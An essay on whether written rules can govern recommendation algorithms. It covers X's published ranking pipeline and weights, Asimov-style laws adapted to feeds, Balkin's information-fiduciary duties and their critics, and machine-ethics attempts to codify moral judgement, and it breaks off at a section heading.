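# Can written rules of conduct govern the algorithms that recommend and rank information?

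## How a ranking algorithm orders information, and where a rule can act on it

A ranking algorithm is software that selects items from a large pool and puts them in order for a person. Social media feeds, search engines and the recommender systems of shops and video sites all use one, because nobody could look through the whole pool unaided. In a 2023 statement reproduced in the blog post *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, Twitter put its pool at roughly 500 million posts a day, from which a user gets a handful. The software's designers therefore have a large influence on what people read. Legislators, philosophers and engineers have all proposed limiting that influence with written rules, and whether such rules can work depends partly on how the software works.

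How ranking software can apply an instruction also depends on the kind of instruction. A rule fixes its conditions in advance, so applying it takes little judgement, as with "never show a post by an account the viewer has blocked". A standard, such as "take reasonable care not to recommend harmful posts to children", leaves its content open until somebody judges a particular case. A principle is a general consideration that counts for or against a choice without settling it. "People should decide for themselves what they read" is a reason to offer a chronological feed, but other reasons may outweigh it. An objective is a quantity to maximise or minimise, such as the minutes a person spends watching. Ordinary ranking software handles rules and objectives directly. It can use a standard or a principle only after somebody turns the words into a test or a number, or has a language model interpret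 them.

### One request to X's For You feed

X, formerly Twitter, is the only major social network that has published parts of its ranking code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X first released code on 31 March 2023, under its current owner, Elon Musk. It published a redesigned system on 20 January 2026 and added to it in May and August. The code runs For You, the app's default feed. The system's steps follow nearly the same order as in 2023, but much has changed within them.

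When a user opens the feed, the software first gathers candidate posts. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026), which rebuilt the published 2023 algorithm for a simulation, reports that the system gathered roughly 1,500 posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. Models of online communities and of who interacts with whom supplied the other half from accounts the user didn't follow. X (2026) names two main sources in the README (the explanatory file) of its May 2026 release. Thunder holds recent posts in memory and supplies those by followed accounts. Phoenix searches posts by other accounts. One neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the closest matches become candidates.

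The system then applies filters, which are yes-or-no tests that remove items. The May README lists ten at this point, including filters for duplicates, posts past an age limit, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen, posts by people the user has blocked or muted, and posts containing a word the user has muted.

The software then predicts what the user would do with each remaining post. Platforms call these actions engagement, meaning anything a user does with an item that a computer can log, such as liking, replying or watching. In 2023 a simple statistical model narrowed the pool, and a neural network called the Heavy Ranker then used several thousand facts about the user, the author and the post to estimate the probability of each kind of action. Since January 2026 a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, has made these predictions. X adapted it from Grok-1, a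 language model by Musk's company xAI, and it relies mainly on what the user has liked, answered and shared. The May README lists fifteen actions, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which traces the August code with the help of AI, puts the number at about sixty.

X's transformer scores each post without access to the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. A rule about the mix of posts in a feed, such as "no more than two posts in ten about dieting", therefore has to be applied after scoring.

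The software then multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds the products to get a score for each post. In the August code, as JOPR describes it, an author's first post in a batch keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and later posts keep less, down to a floor of 25%. Posts by accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts by accounts the user follows. The software can also move one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth place, to give it a chance of being seen. Finally, it weighs each post's score against its similarity to other posts, so that near-identical posts do not appear close together.

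This leaves fifty posts, of which the user gets thirty-five. The extra fifteen allow for losses in the final round of filtering, when the software checks for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore, and keeps only one branch of any conversation. In August, the software could show a post, put it behind a warning, or drop it at this stage. Twenty-six of the checks apply only to posts from accounts the user does not follow, so a post can reach its author's followers and nobody else. The order may change once more after filtering, because the software that places advertisements moves ordinary posts so that adverts appear next to suitable ones.

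### The weighted score

The sum at the centre of all this is short:

score = (weight of action 1 × probability of action 1) + (weight of action 2 × probability of action 2) + …

In January 2026, X described its score as a weighted combination of predicted engagements, as it was in 2023, but the weights have changed. Li and Gao give the 2023 weights for likes, reposts and replies. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the negative weights, and a fuller list by the software vendor PostEverywhere agrees with both. The most complete table for August 2026 is in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a note by the marketing agency Foreground Digital, and its figures match those in JOPR's walk-through.

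| Predicted action | Weight, 2023 | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 for an original post when author and viewer follow each other) |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | not listed |
| Share by copying the link | not listed | 20 |
| Negative feedback short of a report | −74 | −43.2 (not interested), −58.8 (mute), −31.2 (block) |
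| Report | −369 | −234 |

In an example with invented probabilities, a calm post has a 10% chance of a like from a given user, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report. With the 2023 weights, it scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 − 0.0001 × 369, or about 0.15. A provocative post is half as likely to get a like, four times as likely to get a reply and five times as likely to get a report. It scores about 0.38, so it ranks above the calm one.

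| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score, 2023 weights | Score, August 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Provocative | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0005 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| Provocative, more reports expected | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.0015 | 0.01 | −0.13 |

If the chance of a report rises to 0.0015, the order of the two posts reverses. The threshold is about 0.0011 under the 2023 weights but about 0.0006 under the August 2026 weights, because X cut the weight of a reply by more than the weight of a report. The calm post has not changed, and neither post has broken a rule. The order depends on the weight given to a reply, which Li and Gao rightly describe as a judgement by the platform, unlike the neural network's forecasts. The example is plausible, since a Stanford-led study, summarised in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), found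 that X's feed wrongly treats outrage as interest.

People often misread these weights, which apply to the predicted chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, not to counts of likes or reports. The claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), is therefore mistaken. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to have any effect. X gives the same explanation in a code comment: the weights reflect how often an action occurs as well as how much X values it. The 2023 version also used predicted probabilities, as Narayanan (2023) explained within weeks of its release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. A researcher was therefore wrong to tell Engadget that the 2023 version had added up actual likes and shares and that only the new one works from likelihoods.

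### What X says it removed, and what it holds back

In the May README, X claims that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics from the system." If that were true in the broad sense, a written rule would have little left in the pipeline to act on.

The first half of the claim is plausible if "feature" is read in the engineers' sense of an input to the predicting model. Further down the file, X narrows the claim to no manual feature engineering "for content relevance". A record of the user's behaviour has replaced the several thousand inputs of 2023. The second half, about heuristics (rules of thumb), fits badly with the rest of the file, which lists twelve filters across the two rounds, a weight for every predicted action, a reduction for repeated authors and an adjustment for accounts the user does not follow. People chose all of these, and the August code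 adds more, including the bonus for mutual followers and a rule that videos shorter than ten seconds get no credit for being watched.

In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Wiedemann, of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, points out that outsiders could once have looked in the source code for the preferences that determine which posts suit which people. Those preferences are now inside a trained network, which learned them from data, and outsiders can no longer read them.

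The releases also have gaps, which have changed over time. In 2023 Twitter withheld its trained models and the data used to train them, citing safety and privacy. It also withheld the code for training models to detect most kinds of policy violation. It did publish the weights given to actions such as replies and reposts, but separately from the main code, because engineers change them often and store them elsewhere. Narayanan noticed that the file of weights had already changed once since the release. This may be why *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, values a reply at 27 reposts, compared with 13.5 in the table above.

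X updated that first repository in 2025, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the updated code, some 615,000 lines, in *A Code-Level Audit of X*. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision backwards as far as the code allowed. At 13 points they could go no further because the live system depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. The components that decide which posts to filter and how to rank the rest fell into the two least inspectable of the audit's four classes. At best, a reader could see that the code calls another system for a decision, but not how that system makes it.

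In January 2026 X became less open on one point, withholding the weights "for security reasons". The May release came with a small trained model that anyone can run, but its README gave the formula without the weights. The August release included them. X also let outside researchers train and run the scoring model before publication, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026). The August weights may already be out of date, because Musk announced two further changes to the algorithm in October, as Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

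Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X has kept private the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post violates its written policies. The company says spammers would use them to get round the rules. A reader of the published code can therefore see what happens to a post labelled as a violation, but not how it got the label.

### Where a written rule can act

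Filters suit rules in the strict sense, because both give a yes or a no. An unusually clear example in the August code is a filter X wrote for Brazil's 2026 elections. It removes certain posts from recommendations, and X's engineers copied the relevant passage of the statute into a comment above the code. Filters work best when the condition is something a computer can look up, such as a date or a blocked account. For "violence" or "spam", another model has to classify the post first, and it will make mistakes. X's two sets of tests allow for those mistakes. X uses spam detectors that catch as much as possible, and so raise more false alarms, only on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, because a false alarm on a followed account would hide something the user had asked for.

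A weight, by contrast, lets one prediction offset another. Under the 2023 weights, raising the chance of a report by 0.001 lowers a post's score by 0.369 points, and raising the chance of a reply by 0.027 restores about the same amount. Because high enough scores on other predictions can offset any negative weight, a weight can discourage something, but prohibiting it requires a filter.

Li and Gao go further and argue that the problem is adding engagement signals together, whatever their weights. In their simulation, calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election, changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between posts linking to low-credibility and high-credibility sources, and sometimes widened it. Adding a threshold did narrow the gap. It scaled down a post's score unless its predicted replies and quotations were high enough, because Li and Gao treat these as signs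 of thought. That assumption is open to doubt, since the provocative post above wins because of its replies, but their data offer some support for it. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33% of the total for low-credibility posts and 46% for high-credibility ones. Nobody has yet tested the threshold on X's users.

Rules about the mix of posts in a feed belong in the adjustments made after scoring, which can change the order of posts. With the August weights, the provocative post scores 0.108 and the calm one 0.077. If the provocative post comes from a stranger and the calm one is an original post by someone the user follows, the 25% reduction lowers the provocative post's score to 0.081, which still ranks it just above the calm one. If the provocative post is instead its author's second in the batch, its score drops to 0.068 and it ranks below the calm one. Adjustments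 can also serve the company's own interests. In 2023, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers by two to four. Narayanan warned against reading that as two to four times the audience, because the effect of a score on reach depends on how users respond.

A rule could also act deeper in the system, on the training objective. The network learns to predict whatever its designers train it on, which at X means logged actions. They could instead train it to predict whether users say afterwards that a post was worth their time. X has a place for a survey at position twelve in the feed, but none of the weights in Foreground Digital's table is for a survey answer. Somebody has to express a written rule as examples or as a quantity to predict before it can be used in training, whereas a filter can take the rule as a sentence. The rule may still have a wide effect. Narayanan points out that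 two different algorithms trained on the same data behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data.

People also decide which version of a feed to keep. Engineers show a new version to some users and the old one to others, then compare the results. A written rule can govern the decision, for example by requiring them to reject any change that raises the rate of reports, however much time people spend on the feed. Such a rule may affect the feed more than any single filter, because every later change has to pass it. But it need not appear in the code, so someone reading X's repository could find the code that runs experiments without learning what counts as success.

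The law acts on the company, which then has to decide where in the pipeline to comply. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which Bekavac and Mayer use as the background to their audit, requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one recommender option that does not rely on profiling the user (Article 38). These platforms must also assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as harm to minors or to elections (Articles 34 and 35). The duty to explain a recommender's main parameters in plain language (Article 27) also binds smaller platforms, except those run by micro or small enterprises. X lists legal compliance as one purpose of its visibility filters, along with product quality, user trust and the protection of revenue. Article 38 is close to a rule, since a platform either offers a feed without profiling or does not. The duty to reduce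 systemic risks is a standard, and a company could try to meet it with a new filter, a lower weight, a different training target or a change in how its staff judge experiments.

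## Laws for algorithms modelled on Asimov's, and who they would bind

The best-known short list of rules for governing machines is the three laws that the American science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots in the 1942 story "Runaround". The robots' makers had built the laws into their brains. De Cooman and Petit (2023) point out in *Asimov for Lawmakers* that the stories describe the laws failing. Even so, the European Parliament cited them in a 2017 resolution on robotics, and in 2020 a French congressman proposed putting them in the preamble to the constitution. Hedlund and Persson (2024) report in *Who Should Obey Asimov's Laws of Robotics* that in 2007 South Korea planned a robot ethics charter built around the laws, but that the 2018 revision does not mention them.

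Kent Anderson adapted the laws to feeds and search engines in *Updating Asimov*, a 2017 essay for The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog he founded about academic publishing.

| Law | Asimov, for robots | Anderson, for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Do not injure a person, or stand by while a person comes to harm. | Do not mislead or harm a person, or stand by while this happens. |
| Obedience | Obey people's orders, unless they conflict with the harm law. | The same. |
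| Third law | Protect your own existence, unless that conflicts with the harm or obedience law. | Stop working if you conflict with the harm or obedience law. |

Anderson, who had spent a career running scientific journals, complained that nobody is responsible any longer for what people read. In print, an editor chose the contents of an issue, the publisher sent it out, and the postal worker who carried it changed nothing. Facebook, Google and Twitter now deliver what people read, but they also select and reorder it. Anderson had seen a two-hour-old Associated Press story placed above a newer version of itself, and he describes a feed that puts a police shooting above a video of goats in pyjamas. Important scientific papers appear briefly and are then buried under trivia. Each person gets a different selection, so people can't easily know what anybody else has seen. The software selects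 for clicks with no moral check, in ways that its own makers don't fully understand, and Anderson wanted the three laws to provide that check.

### Anderson's laws applied to a feed

The harm law could work as a ban on showing false or dangerous posts. The duty not to stand by is harder to apply, because a feed shows a few dozen posts out of hundreds of millions and leaves out the rest. The omitted posts include a correction of a rumour the user believes and a recall notice for a car seat she owns, and leaving out either one lets her be misled or harmed. There will always be more such posts than places in the feed, and the law provides no way to choose among them or to tell when the software has done enough.

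Deleting the words about inaction causes a different problem. Asimov tried it in "Little Lost Robot", which Clarke (1993) analyses in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*. A robot that may not injure people but has no duty to protect them could drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then be free to let it fall. A platform company would have an easier excuse. It could argue that its software had misled nobody and had only passed on what users had written.

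It can also be hard to tell what harms a person. In Asimov's "Liar!", a mind-reading robot tells people what they want to hear because it knows the truth would hurt them. Hedlund and Persson compare the robot to recommender systems, which please users immediately but, they think, leave them worse off in the long run. Anderson's ban on misleading people would rule out the robot's lies, but telling the truth would still conflict with its duty not to cause pain.

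The obedience law depends on people giving compatible orders. On a social network, a viewer may mute a word while an author wants every follower to see a post containing it. An advertiser pays for a prominent place, and the owner sets the weights that decide most cases. Even a single user gives conflicting orders, because what people click on often differs from what they say they want. Clarke notes that Asimov's version gives nobody's orders priority, not even those of the robot's owner, so one person can cancel another's. He considers this consistent with democratic principles, but on a platform with hundreds of millions of users, any order would soon be cancelled.

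Hedlund and Persson would have the software obey only "authorised" people, which keeps out hackers but doesn't settle the conflict above, in which everyone is using the service as intended. *Beyond Asimov*, by the American engineers Murphy and Woods (2009), offers a better answer. One of its three laws, in the wording reprinted in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics*, requires a robot to "respond to humans as appropriate for their roles". Platforms already do something like this. A viewer's decision to block an account works as a filter that no author can override, whereas an author's wish for a larger audience isn't binding. Someone still has to decide what each role may demand, and on a commercial platform that is the owner.

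Anderson's third law departs furthest from Asimov's, because it requires the software to switch itself off rather than preserve itself. The nearest equivalent in Asimov is a remark in the first robot story that a robot would become inoperable long before it could break the law against harm. Clarke points out that this would require another controller that could detect any potential breach and immobilise the robot, and he suspects that building one would strain both the technology and the science behind it.

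A large feed would have to stop almost at once. If just one post in a million misleads the person who sees it, a service that shows a billion posts a day would break the harm law a thousand times a day, or about once every minute and a half. The obedience law might stop it sooner, since the service cannot obey both an author who wants a post seen and a viewer who has blocked that author. Stopping can also do harm. If a search engine shuts down, a parent whose child has swallowed a battery cannot get advice from it. Asimov ranked his laws so that a higher one overrides a lower one, but Anderson's third law has no exception, so the software must stop even when stopping hurts someone.

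Anderson may have meant something narrower. His example is the broadcasting of murders, which he says no algorithm should allow: "It should shut down, at the very least." If he means only that the algorithm should stop recommending that one video, the law describes an ordinary filter. The filter then needs a test to distinguish a video of a murder from a film scene or a news report, and the three laws don't provide one.

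### Clarke's case against laws inside the machine

Clarke read Asimov's stories as thought experiments about a design and concluded that no set of rules can dependably control what robots do. A robot has to work out who counts as human and what counts as an order or as harm, and in the stories people exploit these definitions. The laws are also incomplete, and to account for how Asimov's robots behave, Clarke had to write down others that Asimov never stated, including one that makes a robot do the job it was programmed for and one that stops robots from building robots not bound by the laws. The longer list was harder to apply than the original and still did not guarantee good behaviour. Clarke expected any real attempt to write such laws to end in "fuzzy generalities" that no programmer could turn into code, because their content would have to come from ethics by way of politics.

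The robot in "Runaround" fails in a different way. It has a weak order to approach a dangerous place and a strong tendency to protect itself, so it circles the place at the distance where the two are equal. Asimov states his laws as a strict ranking, but in this story they behave like the weights in X's score, where enough of one thing offsets another. A feed can't get stuck in the same way, because a sum of weighted predictions always ranks the items, which resolves any conflict without anyone noticing it.

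Clarke's conclusion is too broad. Asimov picked cases that made good plots, and remarked that the laws had just enough ambiguity to supply new plots. A rule that fails in a story may work well in the situations a machine usually meets. Some rules also avoid ambiguous words. For example, a filter that removes posts by blocked accounts constrains a feed quite reliably. Clarke's conclusion does hold for laws as general as Asimov's and Anderson's, which depend on words like "harm" that a computer can't apply just by looking something up. Philosophers disagree about the moral question of whether any list of principles could capture what such words mean.

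Clarke did think the laws could serve as guidelines for the people who design and run the machines, and he wanted legislators to decide in advance who pays when a machine does damage. Asimov's fiction makes assigning responsibility look easier than it is, because in most of the stories the manufacturer never sells its robots and so remains responsible for them. Feeds resemble the fiction in this respect, since the company runs the software on its own computers and can change it at any time. De Cooman and Petit conclude from Asimov's work that building rules into a machine never removes the need for ordinary law.

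### Laws for the people who run the algorithm

In the discussion under Anderson's essay, one reader replaced "an algorithm" in the three laws with "a journal" or "a publisher", and observed that people don't manage to follow them either. The reply was that accountability keeps people and publishers in check, whereas algorithms aren't accountable and so need rules. This is the best argument for Anderson's project. Anderson adds that codified duties would create liability for misinformation, allow somebody to monitor compliance, and make bad business models hard to sustain. Even a vague duty can have such effects. "Reasonable care" is vague too, and companies spend a great deal of money on meeting it.

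The comparison with publishers, however, supports a far narrower duty than Anderson's harm law, because a publisher answers for what it prints and hardly ever for what it leaves out. Laws meant to create liability also have to bind someone who can be held liable. A publisher has money and can appear in court, but a ranking algorithm cannot be sued. Hedlund and Persson argue on philosophical grounds that today's machines cannot be responsible, because a responsible agent has to be aware of what it is doing and able to do otherwise. They take this as a good reason not to hand complex decisions to machines at all.

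In a 2016 lecture on updating Asimov's laws for an age of big data, Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, had already argued that the laws we need are legal duties of the people and organisations that use robots and algorithms. The argument rests on four ideas.

Balkin uses the term "homunculus fallacy" for the mistaken belief that a little person with good or bad intentions sits inside the program. Anderson comes close to it when he calls algorithms "direct, shameless, and relentless". A feed that favours angry replies does so because somebody gave replies a high weight and somebody kept that version after a trial, not because the program likes anger. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech in the Algorithmic Society*, describes the technology as a way for some people to exercise power over others, and thinks that worrying about the machine draws attention away from the people who use it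 this way.

The substitution effect explains why the fallacy is tempting. People use robots and algorithms in place of human beings, but only for certain purposes, and in *The Path of Robotics Law*, Balkin (2015) expects them to do so inconsistently and often opportunistically. A feed can replace an editor in selecting stories without anyone taking on the editor's responsibility for the selection, and companies can exploit that gap. In a review of Balkin's 2018 article for the online law journal Jotwell, Tal Zarsky describes large platforms that claim free-speech protection against regulation but say they are private parties when users ask them to respect free speech.

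The other two ideas concern what the duties are. The law requires a fiduciary, such as a doctor or lawyer, to act in good faith for another person, usually because that person depends on the fiduciary and can't check their work. Balkin argues that search engines and social networks are information fiduciaries because they know a great deal about their users, who know little about them and have to trust them. Their duties would be lighter than a doctor's, partly because selling the use of personal data pays for the service and partly because users don't expect a search engine to look after their health. The central duty is to avoid behaving like a con artist, who wins people's trust to get information from them and then works against their interests.

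Balkin's duty is much smaller than Anderson's. If a feed's software detects from a woman's behaviour that she can't resist gambling, and fills her screen with betting posts because she will open them, the company has used what it knows about her against her. That is close to Balkin's description of a con artist. If the same feed shows her a false rumour because her friends have replied to it, the betrayal is harder to see. Both actions would break Anderson's harm law. Balkin's duty is still a standard, and Zarsky expects it to be hard to put into legal language.

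Algorithmic nuisance is modelled on pollution law and covers harm to people who have no contract with the company. Balkin's examples come mostly from lending and hiring. An employer with few vacancies may reasonably use software that rejects many suitable applicants, so long as it accepts few unsuitable ones. The employer has not been careless, but the rejected applicants are harmed, and the harm grows as other companies reuse the same scores. A careful factory can likewise produce too much smoke. Feeds can also harm people who don't use them, such as a man who has never opened an account and loses his job over a false accusation that the software spread. Inspectors can measure smoke, but they have no comparable instrument for a feed's effect on public life.

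Balkin derives three laws from these ideas. First, those who operate algorithms owe good faith to their users. Second, businesses that are not fiduciaries still have duties to the public. Third, the main public duty is to avoid shifting the harms of one's algorithms onto others. Duties of transparency and due process follow from all three laws.

### The dispute over information fiduciaries

The fiduciary idea quickly became popular, and in December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic US senators introduced a bill to apply it to online services. The legal scholars Khan and Pozen (2019) then criticized the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They agreed with Balkin that the law should intervene against the large platforms, but feared that the fiduciary approach would lead to complacency about the platforms' power.

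Khan and Pozen's first objection, as they put it in *Symposium*, a summary of their article, is that a company like Facebook would have divided loyalties, because its directors already owe duties to its shareholders and what is good for users will often be bad for shareholders. Advertisers are the only customers who pay, so the company has little reason to put users first unless it gives up advertising based on their behaviour, which Balkin had ruled out requiring. They also found the comparison with doctors weak. A doctor needs to know a patient's symptoms to provide treatment, but Facebook does not need to follow people around the internet to connect them with their friends, and it makes giving up that data a condition of using the service. Users have also agreed to little of this, since surveys suggested that more than two-thirds of them did not know the company collected data to classify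 their interests.

Khan and Pozen also doubted that the idea would help regulations survive a First Amendment challenge, which Balkin had presented as one of its main benefits. They argued that most of the harm comes from Facebook's business model and market dominance. In a passage that *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) quotes, they wrote that treating platforms as fiduciaries would at best solve a small part of the platforms' problems.

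Balkin restated the theory in 2020 and made some concessions. The duties were now confidentiality, care and loyalty, and they would also bind any company that received the data. He maintained that they were fully consistent with what managers owe to shareholders, but expected them to transform existing business models. He also said that they could not replace competition law. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Balkin proposed that, in return, platforms should have to accept fiduciary duties, let other companies' applications connect to theirs, and allow regulators to inspect their algorithms.

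Balkin has the better argument about shareholders. Directors have to keep a company within the law even when that costs money, and nobody thinks obeying a minimum wage law makes them disloyal to investors. The point about incentives still holds, though, because a company that depends on advertising will interpret "loyalty" as narrowly as the courts allow. *Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty*, from the Yale Journal of Law and Technology, concludes that later work has partly answered the objection from corporate law. It also reports complaints that loyalty is a vague idea and will not scale to whole platforms, and considers US federal legislation unlikely in the near term.

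### Replacement laws

Murphy and Woods kept Asimov's format but changed whom the laws address, because they thought his left too much of the work of keeping people safe to the robot. Their first law addresses humans, who may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards. A robot may protect itself only if it can also hand over control smoothly. For a feed, a smooth handover would mean that staff can quickly withdraw a new version and users can switch to a plain chronological list. The requirement to meet professional standards is less helpful, because ranking has no settled standards like those for bridges or surgery.

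*The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from law professor Pasquale's 2020 book, uses self-driving cars to show why Asimov's laws are hard to apply. The cars could prevent many thousands of deaths but also put hundreds of thousands of drivers out of work, and the laws do not specify whether losing a job is a harm. Pasquale's four replacement laws bind the people who build AI. AI should complement professionals instead of replacing them, should not pass itself off as human or intensify arms races, and should always identify its creator, controller and owner.

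None of the four laws covers how to rank posts. The one about identity is the most relevant, because Pasquale adds a further duty to it. Since a system that learns may drift from what its makers intended, he requires them to build in limits on how it changes and keep a record of what influenced it. Anyone who later disables the limits takes over the responsibility. This duty applies to a ranking network that learns from its users' behaviour, and the record would help an investigator find out why the network had started to favour a certain type of post.

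Hedlund and Persson took the opposite approach, keeping almost all of Asimov's wording and putting "AI developers have a responsibility to see to it that" in front of each law. They included the law Asimov added later, which forbids harm to humanity and takes priority over the others. They then imagined a developer of a recommender system, and assumed that such systems show people mainly opinions they already hold, that this damages democracy, and that damage to democracy harms humanity. On these assumptions, the developer must not let the software give different results to different people who make the same search. Hedlund and Persson think the exercise "worked pretty well", with two small changes to the wording. But the result depends mostly on the assumptions. A developer who believed that personal recommendations help people find reliable information could derive the opposite duty from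 the same law.

If the law binds a person or a company instead of the algorithm, they can explain a decision, correct it and pay for the damage, but its vague words remain vague. Hedlund and Persson add that developers can be responsible even for behaviour they did not foresee, much as parents are for a small child, because they train the system and continue to supervise it.

Goodrum and Goodrum (2024), in *Beyond the Three Laws*, would make data scientists fiduciaries, whereas Balkin would put the fiduciary duty on the business. For a feed, the business is the better choice, because the data scientist who trains the network may have no say over the weight given to replies, and the manager who sets that weight may never have seen the training data.

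## Can moral judgement be written down as rules?

A company bound by a law still has to make its software comply. If a feed may not show posts that mislead or harm people, a person or a program has to decide which posts those are, thousands of times a second. If a finite list of stated principles settled every case, a computer could make these decisions, and outsiders could check the results against the list. Codifiability is the claim that such a list is possible. In moral philosophy, generalists hold that morality is best understood in terms of principles, and particularists deny it.

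Engineers faced the same question in machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral decision-making into computers. Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, and the philosopher Colin Allen contrasted two approaches. In top-down design, engineers choose moral principles and program the machine to apply them. In bottom-up design, the machine learns how to behave from examples or experience. Yale Scientific illustrates Wallach's thinking with a robot that cares for elderly people. Its designers can foresee that a patient may refuse medicine, so they can program the response directly. When they can't foresee the situations, they need principles or learning. The designers of a feed need them from the start, because nobody can foresee what people will post.

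### Duties that can outweigh one another

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, built several programs to find out how much of ethics a machine could compute. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes two of them. The first, Jeremy, applies Jeremy Bentham's utilitarian theory, which holds that the right action is the one likely to produce the most net pleasure, counting everyone equally. For each person an action affects, the user estimates the pleasure or displeasure, from 2 to −2, and its likelihood, which the program converts to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. Jeremy multiplies each pair of numbers and adds up the products. X's weighted score has the same form, but uses clicks and replies instead of pleasure.

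The Andersons moved on from this theory because it can permit killing one person to save five. They turned to the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 listed seven prima facie duties, including keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. A prima facie duty holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a particular case, and left that to careful judgement. The Andersons feared that people would use this freedom to justify whatever they wanted to do, so they tried to have a computer learn such a procedure.

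Their program MedEthEx deals with a single dilemma. A patient has refused a treatment, and the health worker must either accept the decision or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. A refusal is fully autonomous if the patient understands the situation and is free of outside pressure and of distortions such as pain or irrational fear. Possible harm and lost quality of life each have three levels, and the refusal is either fully autonomous or not, which makes 18 cases. The program was given the correct answers to four cases and searched for the least specific rule that fitted them all. That rule also settled the other 14.

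| Patient's refusal | Harm from refusing | Quality of life lost | Right response | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | Any level | Any level | Accept | 9 |
| Not fully autonomous | None | None or some | Accept | 2 |
| Not fully autonomous | None | A great deal | Try again | 1 |
| Not fully autonomous | Some or severe | Any level | Try again | 6 |

Anderson and colleagues decided against giving each duty a fixed weight, and two of their training cases show why. In one, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy because he has convinced himself that he doesn't have cancer. Trying again to change his mind scores two points better than accepting his refusal on both harm and doing good, and two points worse on autonomy. Trying again is the right answer, so the weights of harm and doing good must together exceed the weight of autonomy. In the other case, a man refuses a life-saving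 antibiotic because of long-held religious beliefs. Trying again now scores four points better on both harm and doing good, and three worse on autonomy. Here accepting is right, so the same two weights must total less than three-quarters of the weight of autonomy, and no positive weights meet both conditions.

Weighted scores could still express such a rule, because suitable weights would exist if a fully autonomous refusal counted for ten points instead of two. But somebody would have to notice the problem and change the scale, and the problem would be much harder to notice in a feed with dozens of predicted actions.

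MedEthEx shows that a computer can learn how to settle conflicts between duties, at least in a small domain where experts agree. It leaves the harder part to people, who had to decide before the program could run that the religious man's refusal was fully autonomous and the cancer patient's was not. The correct answers came from the project's own ethicist and a book by two bioethicists, and the method cannot learn anything where experts disagree. A similar program for feeds could decide what to do with a post once somebody had labelled it "somewhat misleading" and "very useful".

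### The argument against codification

The philosophical case against a machine that works from a list of principles has three premises:

1. Acting well requires correct judgement in new cases.
2. No finite set of principles yields that judgement.
3. A machine that follows rules has only its principles.

It follows that the machine will sometimes act wrongly where a good judge would not.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, used a version of this argument against weapons that choose their own targets. They held that a machine could exercise moral judgement only if people could codify it, and that people can't. In their view, neither better sensors nor any later advance in AI would change this. Their conclusion is stronger than the one above, because they deny that the machine exercises moral judgement at all. The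 weaker conclusion matters more for feeds, since most people care what a feed shows them, not whether the software has judged anything.

A feed receives new posts every second, but most are new only in ways that don't call for moral judgement. For example, a filter can remove a new post by a blocked account without any moral judgement.

Brad Hooker defends rule consequentialism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if nearly everybody accepted it. Acting well then means following a good code, even when breaking it would do slightly more good in a particular case. A shared code lets people predict what others will do and plan around it. Authors can likewise plan better if they know which posts a feed will demote.

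The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes principles that explain what makes something good from principles that people can follow, which helps Hooker's case. "Buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market but gives an investor little guidance, whereas anyone can follow the advice "hold a diversified portfolio". Similarly, "show children what is good for them" may explain why one feed is better than another, but software can apply the rule "send no notifications to children's accounts after ten at night". Hooker accepts that people need sensitivity and imagination to see whether a rule applies, so his theory reduces the need for judgement without removing it.

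### Reasons that change sides

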